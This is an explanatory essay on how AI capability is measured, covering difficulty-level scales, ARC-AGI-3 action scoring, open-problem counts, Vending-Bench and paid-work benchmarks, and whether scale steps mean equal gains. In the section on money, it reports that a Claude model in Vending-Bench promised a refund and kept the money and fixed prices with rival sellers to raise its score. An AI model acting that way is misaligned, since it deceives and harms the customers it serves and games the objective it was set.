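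Profiles can also explain scores that look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard (olympiad problems), although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities on three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem is at level 2 or below on those scales, while a typical OlymMATH Hard problem is at about 4, sometimes 5. The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, which requires less reasoning than OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

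Zhou and colleagues call these ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. In the 2025 version, they interpret this to mean that doubling the level halves the logarithm of a model's odds of success. That can't be right for a logistic curve. Llama's odds are even at level 4.3, so their logarithm is zero. Halving zero leaves it unchanged, so Llama would also get half the questions right at level 8.6.

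The position of zero isn't settled either. The rule of thumb puts a question that one person in 100 can answer at level 3, but a formula in a later paper by some of the same researchers puts it at level 2. Moving every level down by one doesn't change the steps between levels, but it does change their ratios. Levels 6 and 3 become 5 and 2, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 2.5.

### How well the levels predict success on new tasks

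If the levels capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using only each question's 18 levels and how hard it is to guess the answer. For comparison, they trained one predictor on simple numerical summaries of the words in each question and another by fine-tuning a language model on the full text.

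The table shows how often each method gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 83.9% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
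| From new tasks | 81.0% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| From new benchmarks | 74.7% | 69.2% | 48.0% |

The levels did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but did better on new ones. Their predicted chances of success were also more accurate, off by an average of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. They did less well with OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, for which the figure on new benchmarks was 71%. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection has too few very hard questions.

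These results support the order of the levels but not their spacing. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that only check whether a level is above or below a threshold, so its predictions would be the same if the levels were numbered 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The results also come entirely from AI models, so they provide no evidence that one person in 1,000 can answer a level-4 question.

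### Calibration against real test results

Zhou and colleagues took their rule of thumb from statistics on how many people complete each stage of education and extended it to all 18 scales. Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings on a sample of 900 questions and found good agreement, but this shows only that people and GPT-4o interpret the rubrics similarly.

Rubric ratings may not be reliable for every ability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) used similar rubrics for workplace tasks, with both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rating each question. The study dropped two abilities, attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), because the ratings did not agree reliably.

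In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) compared the levels with real test results, using questions with known success rates from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a British health study and two other collections. None of these samples represents the whole world, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how many people worldwide would answer each question correctly, allowing for age, schooling and what people forget after leaving school.

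They then measured how quickly the estimated share of people who succeed falls from one level to the next. If the rule of thumb were right, this share would fall tenfold with each level on every scale.

| Scale | Drop in successful people per level | Drop over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (time to read and complete) | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17-fold | 290-fold |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7-fold | 45-fold |
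| Knowledge | 5.1-fold | 26-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | Almost none | Almost none |

The same level can therefore represent different difficulty for people on different scales. Llama's ability of 4.3 in natural sciences would correspond to questions that one person in 2,000 can answer if each level above the first reduces that share tenfold, but about one in 220 if the reduction is 5.1-fold. On the comprehension scale, questions at higher levels were not noticeably harder for people. On the scale for understanding other minds, people succeeded slightly more often at higher levels, probably because there were too few questions.

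The new figures are also uncertain. To test the language models' estimates, Romero and colleagues gave them the results of one group, such as younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was 0.5 to 0.7. Using the group's unadjusted results gave a correlation of about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the estimates worse. Nobody can check the estimates for the whole world, because no test has been given to a representative sample of humanity.

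### Above the level that anyone reaches

The scales have no upper limit in principle, but the rubrics stop at 5+, which covers everything from rare expertise to problems that nobody can solve. Some of the 15 models already had abilities above 5. To estimate these, Zhou and colleagues extended the curve beyond their hardest questions using an artificial data point that assumes complete failure at level 20 and gets half the total weight in the fit. An ability estimate of 6 or 7 therefore depends partly on that assumption, much as a time horizon beyond METR's longest tasks depends on the assumed shape of its curve.

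The 2025 version proposes a second rubric to sort the hardest questions into levels 5 to 10+. With a population of about 8 billion, a question that only one person could answer would be at about level 10.9. If nobody can answer a question, the share is zero and the formula gives an infinite level, whether the question is slightly or far beyond the most capable person. A rubric could still assign such questions a level based on what they require, but the level would no longer correspond to a share of people.

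Checking the levels against people becomes impractical long before that. Testers would have to give a level-8 question to about 30 million people to have a 95% chance of finding even one who can answer it.

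## Moves, solved problems and money

Some results can be counted without first rating how hard the task was, such as the moves a player needed to finish a game, the open problems a mathematician solved, or the dollars left in a till. These counts all have a true zero and can be used for both people and machines, but it is less clear how well they measure ability.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of 135 small puzzle games on a 64×64 grid. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and later levels combine the rules into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are for ARC Prize's own tests, and 55 are for a contest.

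The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts any input that affects the game as an action, but doesn't count reasoning or the use of tools. If people need h actions for a level and the system needs a, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 0.25 for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 0.01. Later levels count for more. If a game has L levels and the system completes the first k, with level scores s₁ to s_k, then

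game score = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + k × s_k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

The game score also can't exceed what the system would get if it scored 1 on every level it completed. The total score is the average of all game scores and ranges from 0% to 100%.

Suppose a system completes a game with three levels.

| Level | Human baseline (actions) | System's actions | (h / a)² | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
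| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 36 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 3 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.0, and dividing by 6 gives 100%, even though the system took twice as many actions as people on level 1. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that a score of 100% means a system was at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If the system had got stuck on level 3, it would have scored 42.5%.

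The score is capped, so it can't show how far a system exceeds the human baseline. A system scores 100% whether it matches the baseline on every level or needs half as many actions. On a single level, a system reaches the maximum of 1.15 with 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and any further saving adds nothing.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco, paying them for 90-minute sessions plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize reports 458 participants, while *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an AI system for such games, gives 486. Each person saw a game only once and had at most 30 minutes to finish it.

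The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. It originally used the second-best player's count, but found that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make that count impossible to match. It switched to the median and raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, which together added about half a percentage point to scores.

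ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. This means that at least two people solved each game, and that ARC Prize removed or revised games that proved too hard. In its data for the public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), from 10 of 10 on one game to 2 of 14 on another.

The baseline leaves out people who didn't finish a level, so it reflects the pace of a typical successful player, and a typical member of the public would score well below 100%. On a game called sp80, only two of 12 people completed all six levels. Even if all 12 had played with perfect efficiency as far as they got, their average score would have been at most about 35%.

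### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The Decoder reported that all leading models scored below 1% at launch. The table shows how quickly this changed. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
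| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that, with these features on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

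ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It prefers the standard setup for comparing developers, since all models work under the same conditions. For comparing models with people, the other setup seems closer to what the human players had, because people don't have to rely on a few written notes to remember earlier moves.

Small systems have improved too. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours, with no internet access, and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

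Action counts show efficiency gains that the capped score leaves out. With its memory features on and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. Without the cap, a level completed with 51.7% fewer actions would score about 4.3. The model's total scores at six reasoning settings were all between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar result for another agent, which equalled or beat the human baseline on 66% of the levels it completed and got the maximum level score on 62% of them.

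ARC Prize could report the ratio of a system's actions to people's, which isn't capped at human performance. But this ratio would eventually stop falling too, because every level of a game takes some minimum number of actions. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), estimates that minimum from players who already understood the game. If people need 40 actions on their first try and the minimum is 15, no system can get the ratio below 0.375.

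Action counts also measure only how much experience of the game a system needs. A model can work through thousands of possible moves in its reasoning before it makes one, and none of those count as actions. GPT-6 Astra needed half as many actions as people but still cost about ten times as much. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games in ARC Prize's own test set. People cost about $13 per attempt plus the $5 bonus, or about $35 per solved game at a 42% success rate.

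### Problems that no person has solved

Human performance doesn't limit scores on tasks that people have failed at. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program that can check a proposed answer. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Nobody knew of one when Epoch AI set the problem, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

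Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives three reasons for the collection. First, mathematicians have sorted the problems by significance, so a minor result doesn't look like a major one. Second, the list is fixed, so everyone can see how many problems remain unsolved, whereas readers can't tell from news of an AI proof how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve. According to an undated 2026 comment on Understanding AI, three of the 50 problems had been solved, mostly less interesting ones. Third, Epoch AI wants to see whether AI can develop new theory to solve a problem, because even AI's most impressive results up to July 2026 had only applied known techniques.

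The collection can include only problems whose answers a program can check, which favours finding a particular object over developing a new theory. A list of 50 problems also can't record further successes once all 50 are solved. Epoch AI also recommends optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster, because a system can keep improving on the best human result. These tasks remain useful as tests for longer, though every program has a fastest possible version.

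### Counting famous problems

In October 2026, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results came from about 4,000 problems given to the model. This is a success rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions, which made up 63% of the results. Another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time Leech and colleagues wrote, and 14 more had needed repairs.

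In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and checked when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, by AI or by people with heavy help from it. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in a single year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using unreleased Claude models.

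djbinder found no sign that AI had just been good at finding counterexamples, any one of which is enough to refute a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

This is strong evidence of a sudden change, because people had worked on the same list for decades and the jump is far too large to be luck. It is much weaker evidence of how large the change in ability was. The recent pace of 64 problems a year is 16 times the old record, but this doesn't mean that mathematical ability has risen 16-fold. The list also saturates. Mathematicians had solved at least four of the 100 problems before the recent 32, so at most 64 remain, and at the same pace they would run out within a year. If the remaining problems are harder, the count will rise more slowly even if AI keeps improving.

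The main weakness is that every problem counts equally. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have tried to prove since 1859, adds as much to the total as the least important problem on the list. Mentions in papers determine only which problems are listed, and they are an imperfect guide to difficulty or importance, since papers may mention a problem often because it is old or easy to state.

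Other ways of choosing problems have drawbacks too. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare pairs and judge which is more important. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October results included 90 of these 500 problems. But ProofAtlas sometimes ranks a problem and a more general version of it separately, so one proof of the general version could count as two solved problems.

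Even deciding when a problem was solved can be difficult. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier and nobody had noticed. A count of these changes would include old solutions found in journals as well as new ones.

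Researchers could always add problems to a list that is running out, but the new ones might not be good. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent an open problem whose solution would teach mathematicians nothing, such as finding some extremely distant digit of pi. Tao worries that AI is using up the fruitful problems faster than people can find new ones. A count of solved problems that included the unfruitful ones could grow forever without measuring anything of interest.

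### A simulated business

Measuring results in money at least weights them by importance. Vending-Bench, from the start-up Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in fees. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and keep the machine full over many months, and its score is what the business is worth at the end.

When Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced the test in early 2025, one person tried it for five hours and ended with $844. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. A single person is a very weak human baseline, especially since someone who had run a shop might have done much better.

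Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025 that lasts a simulated year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 on it at the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs didn't test people on this version, but it estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year.

The score has no fixed maximum, so it can keep rising as models improve. In practice, the simulated customers will buy only so many drinks and snacks, which limits what even a perfect manager could earn. The estimate of $63,000 suggests that the models of early 2026 were still far from that limit.

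A model that makes a profit in a simulation won't necessarily make one in a real business. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

### Paid work scored in percentages

Two other tests use real paid work but are scored as percentages. For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks, covering 44 occupations. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good as the expert's.

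OpenAI reported a GDPval score of 38.8% for GPT-5 in September 2025 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. The score can't go above 100%, and a model whose work is always slightly better than the expert's would score the same as one whose work is always far better. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Half of them cost more than $200 and took the original freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

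The index also reports the total price of the completed projects. The best system earned less than $2,000 of a possible $144,000, or under 1.4%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Weighting by price changes the result but leaves a ceiling, because a system that completed every project would earn $144,000 and a better one could earn no more.

A test's score also depends on which work it includes. OpenAI chose sectors that each contribute at least 5% of US GDP. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake, because AI affects some parts of the economy much more than others. Their own test leaves out government and real estate and covers areas such as chip design, biology and trading. This selection may track the most advanced models better, but it makes the score less representative of the whole economy.

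### The case for money

None of the other measures directly counts what people care about, so each has to be related to it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives two examples of why this is difficult. An autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. In scientific discovery, even a low success rate could be transformative, and raising it further might matter less. A benchmark score of 50% therefore means something different in each case.

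Prices reflect how much success and failure matter in a given task. Nobody would pay for an autopilot that crashes on one flight in a hundred. But if a drug is worth $1 billion, a system that finds one in every hundred attempts is worth up to $10 million per attempt. People also pay for qualities that tests often miss, such as tact, speed and asking the right question, if they notice those qualities.

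Money also puts unlike things, such as a legal brief and a repaired website, on a common scale where their prices can be compared and added. The scale has a true zero and no upper limit, and a customer can pay a person or a machine for the same job. This arguably makes money the least bad single measure of what AI is worth to people, though it is harder to defend as a measure of ability.

### Why prices are a poor guide to ability

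Sales can make a model look less useful than the people it replaced, because prices fall as supply grows. Suppose ten law firms each pay a person $200 a day to summarise new court rulings. A model then produces equally good summaries for $2 a day, and 300 firms buy them. Daily sales drop from $2,000 to $600, although 30 times as many firms now get summaries and the first ten alone save $1,980 a day.

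Valuing the model's work at the old human price doesn't solve this. It would give $60,000 a day, but 290 of the firms weren't willing to pay $200. We know the summaries are worth at least $2,580 a day to the buyers, since ten firms would pay at least $200 and the others at least $2. We can't work out from sales figures how much more they are worth.

The Remote Labor Index and similar tests value work at what people charged before AI could do it. Once AI can do a job cheaply, that price is out of date. The market value of a task therefore depends partly on which models exist, so money is not an absolute measure in the sense used here, even though a dollar looks like an independent unit. (Inflation also changes what a dollar buys, but economists can correct for that fairly easily.)

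Benefits can also arrive long after the ability that made them possible. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that computers use constantly, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to have practical value once people understand them. Measured in money, the results would be worth almost nothing today, although few people would describe them as a small advance in ability. Income can also grow without any change in ability, as when a company's customers take a year to adopt the same model.

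Earnings can also exaggerate differences in skill. The essay on y-axes points out that the footballer Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times as fast or kick ten times as hard as an ordinary professional, but the gap between them in earnings and championships could be enormous. When the winner takes most of the prize, a slightly better model could earn nearly all the money.

A business can also make money in ways that don't benefit anyone else. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer in the simulation that it would pay a refund and then kept the money. In a version with several competing vending machines, it also agreed on prices with the other sellers. Both actions raised its score. Earnings also depend on what people can afford to pay, so a treatment for a disease of the poor may earn less than a cosmetic for the rich.

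Vending-Bench avoids the problems of changing prices and slow adoption because every model faces the same simulated customers. But the dollars those customers spend are a game score, no more connected to what people value than the actions in ARC-AGI-3 are. Real customers' spending does reflect what people value, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to the model.

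## Whether equal steps on a scale mean equal gains in ability

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that our measures can usually show which of two models is better, but that none of them is a true interval scale of ability. Although an hour, a bit and a dollar are each a fixed size, on his view we shouldn't treat an extra hour of time horizon as a fixed amount of improvement.

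### Two links between a number and an ability

The argument depends on how closely the number matches the thing measured, for example how closely a test score matches skill at answering that kind of question, and on how closely that skill matches what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Both matches can be loose if we only want to know who is better, but they have to be almost exact if we want to compare the sizes of two gaps.

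Equal gains in vocabulary don't mean equal gains in language ability. Someone who goes from 2,000 words of a foreign language to 3,000 improves far more than someone who goes from 30,000 to 31,000, though both have learned 1,000 words. Similarly, most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and memory athletes train themselves to repeat hundreds without becoming more intelligent in general.

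Time horizons, prediction error, counts of moves and earnings have equal units, as vocabulary size does, but equal amounts need not be equal improvements. Contest ratings come closer to measuring equal improvements, at least in games, because equal steps mean equal changes in the odds of winning, and winning is the aim. For the capability index and the difficulty levels, it is also doubtful that the units are equal, because the size of a step comes from an assumed curve or a written rubric.

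### One update against all earlier progress

Lewis tests the idea on two Anthropic models released less than three months apart. METR's corrected 50% time horizons were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if ability is proportional to minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

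On a log scale, the same update is 1.3 doublings, about a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds to 293 minutes.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, and a lower one would make the comparison less stark. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the model's horizon drops to 431 minutes without publicly available tasks, mostly because this removes its high scores on the handful of RE-Bench tasks. Most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%. With the 431-minute estimate, the update would add about 140 minutes, roughly half of all earlier progress.

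But the oddity doesn't depend on one estimate. If a quantity doubles every six months, it always gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before. Lewis notes that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all the gains up to Opus 4.1, and those estimates are less uncertain.

One could accept that recent updates really are that large, but would then have to describe people's progress in the same way. Someone with a doctorate in mathematics can solve problems that would have taken them thousands of times longer when they were learning times tables, if they could have solved them at all. Few people would say this person has become thousands of times better at maths, although this is only an intuition, and someone who defends measuring ability in minutes could reject it.

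### Why one chart is straight and the other curves upwards

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in roughly a straight line, with a bend in 2024, while METR's best-known chart curves upwards. The difference comes mostly from what each chart plots. METR's formula treats the logarithm of a model's time horizon as its ability, but the chart shows the time horizon itself. Epoch AI's chart shows its ability estimate directly.

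According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Lewis adds that a doubling also corresponds to about 6 percentage points of raw score, the share of METR's tasks a model completes. The table applies both rules to a model starting with an index of 140, a horizon of one hour and a raw score of 60%.

| Capability index | Time horizon | Hours gained | Raw score |
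|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1 hour | | 60% |
| 145 | 2 hours | 1 | 66% |
| 150 | 4 hours | 2 | 72% |
| 155 | 8 hours | 4 | 78% |
| 160 | 16 hours | 8 | 84% |

The first and last columns rise steadily while the hours gained keep doubling, so either chart could be drawn from the same results. The index's actual rate of progress, about 14 points a year, implies 2.8 doublings a year, as does METR's doubling time of 131 days.

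The figure of 6 points per doubling follows from how METR's tasks are spread. They range from about one second of human time to about 30 hours, or 108,000 seconds, which is 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each would contain 6% of them. When a model's horizon doubles, its whole success curve shifts by one doubling, so it completes about 6% more of the tasks. (This fails near the top, where the raw score runs out of room and the horizon doesn't.)

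METR's choice of tasks can't be the whole explanation, because long tasks might have been no harder for models than short ones. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from how long people take on tasks. Suppose that each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by ten, and each step up in the person's ability divides it by ten. If a model progressed steadily to harder tasks, the human time needed for those tasks would then grow exponentially.

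There is decent evidence for this. Studies of how long people take on test questions find that the times vary by ratios, and in the standard models, time grows exponentially with difficulty. METR's maintainers and contractors also differed in speed by a large ratio, although we would normally call their difference in expertise moderate. If Lewis is right, a task's length depends on who does it, since better contractors might have finished a two-hour task in one hour. The log of the horizon would also be a closer measure of ability than the horizon itself. But to confirm this, we would need a difficulty scale that we already knew had equal steps.

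### How the choice of curve sets the size of a step

The capability index uses the logistic curve to set the size of its steps. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark. We can compare the gap between the first two models with the gap between the last two under the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve derived from the normal distribution, and a straight line.

| Assumed curve | Gap from 50% to 88% | Gap from 88% to 98% | Second gap as a share of the first |
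|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 units | 1.9 units | 95% |
| Normal | 1.17 units | 0.88 units | 75% |
| Straight line | 38 points | 10 points | 26% |

The second improvement is either nearly as large as the first or about a quarter of its size, depending on which curve is used. Enough data at the extremes could show which curve is right. Chess organisations switched from the normal curve to the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy to show this, which is why the straight line Ho and colleagues tried fitted about as well.

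METR's horizons also depend on which curve it fits to the data. According to METR, other reasonable curves change the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 of a doubling, and generally change other models' horizons by less.

Lewis considers the choice between standard curves a fairly minor problem for the index. Even replacing every model's index value with its rank barely changes the overall picture, since the two correlate at about 0.97. The choice of curve mainly affects fine comparisons, such as whether one update was bigger than the next.

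A more serious problem is that the index assumes the same kind of curve for every benchmark, allowing only its position and slope to vary. The slopes differ a lot, even between two benchmarks of the same difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index increases the expected score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and by 47 points on ARC-AGI, the abstract puzzles. The formula can handle this difference only if the two curves would have the same shape once stretched to the same width.

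There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all have curves of the same shape. If we drop the assumption that they do, the data determine only the order of the models. We could then stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, adjust each benchmark's curve to match, and still predict exactly the same scores.

School testing has a similar problem when researchers combine tests for different ages into one scale. The gaps between children seem to widen or narrow with age depending on the statistical method, and there is little evidence about which method is right.

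### Whether new tests explain part of the 2024 acceleration

Growth in the index sped up in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up in October. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index grew by about 8 points a year before the change and about 15 afterwards. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, uses the index to check whether METR's result was due to its focus on coding tasks.

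Lewis suspects that the two measures may share a flaw, which would mean their agreement proves less than it seems to. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

One suspected problem with the index is that its tests changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks came out from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release reasoning models. Adding such tests makes a single scale of general ability give more weight to what the new models do best. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI applied to extreme values.

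METR's task set also combines two kinds of task, single actions that take people seconds and longer tasks made up of many actions. Small gains on single actions become large ones over a long task. If a model's success rate on single actions rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks. Lewis finds that raw scores did rise faster from about 25%, which is roughly where the short tasks run out.

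The same idea would explain why passing every short task lowered the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6. METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together, and without failures on the short tasks, the curve can follow the steeper drop in success rate on the long ones.

This explanation of METR's trend doesn't fit the timing well. METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, already longer than the single-action tasks, and the trend accelerated a year and a half later. A model that has just passed that length still fails some short tasks, which would blur the effect, though a year and a half is a long delay to attribute to that.

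Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible growth curves on four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and a combined maths scale. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI allowed for more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress.

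Progress was steady on the fourth measure, WeirdML. This fits Lewis's hypothesis well, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so no newer, steeper tests were added over time. But Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would be hard to detect.

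One way to test the hypothesis would be to recalculate the index using only benchmarks from before 2024. If the acceleration disappeared, that would support the hypothesis, but the acceleration might also disappear just because so little data was left, so Lewis didn't try it. Reasoning models changed how AI works, so some real acceleration is plausible, but we don't know how much of the near-doubling in the index's growth it accounts for.

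### What the scales can show without equal steps

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that equal gains are equally "impressive" and a steeper slope means faster progress. It also warns that other things people care about may not scale linearly with index points. Its disagreement with Lewis is therefore mainly about whether the index can show that equal gains are equally impressive.

One check is to compare the index with people's impressions. In the original version of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people were more impressed by the earlier step. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller, or that they had too little data on the early models. Either could be true, but if we explain away people's impressions whenever they conflict with the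 index, we can't also use them as evidence for it.

Agreement between measures is a better defence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found an average correlation of 0.73. The median was higher between benchmarks in different subjects (0.79) than between those in the same subject (0.68). This supports the idea that models share a broad common ability, but rank correlations don't measure the size of the steps.

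The match between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon is more relevant to step size. METR's difficulties come from timing people and the index's come from models' scores, so equal steps on one scale didn't have to be roughly equal steps on the other. The match is probably the best evidence that the index's spacing isn't arbitrary. But we can't use it to decide whether to count progress in doublings or in hours, because the two scales would match just as well if we turned both into exponentials.

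The agreement also doesn't extend to people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's follow-up to its human comparison, replaces the single scale with four. It places the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge but below experts on abstract puzzles. These positions are uncertain, since only 6% of the possible scores exist and four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups differently. Still, a single index would not show whether a ten-point gain brought models closer to experts on puzzles or put them further ahead on science.

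Measuring tasks by human time can be useful even if equal steps on the scale don't mean equal gains in ability. A manager knows what a day's work is, and can ask whether a model is likely to complete a task that long, which requires only a threshold. But METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Longer horizons also don't translate directly into faster work. Lewis notes that as horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers found effects on their speed ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

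For much research, a ranking is enough. In the article *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Absolute scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings often do. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching the image benchmark ImageNet in size but making it as different as possible otherwise. When they trained the well-known ImageNet models on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

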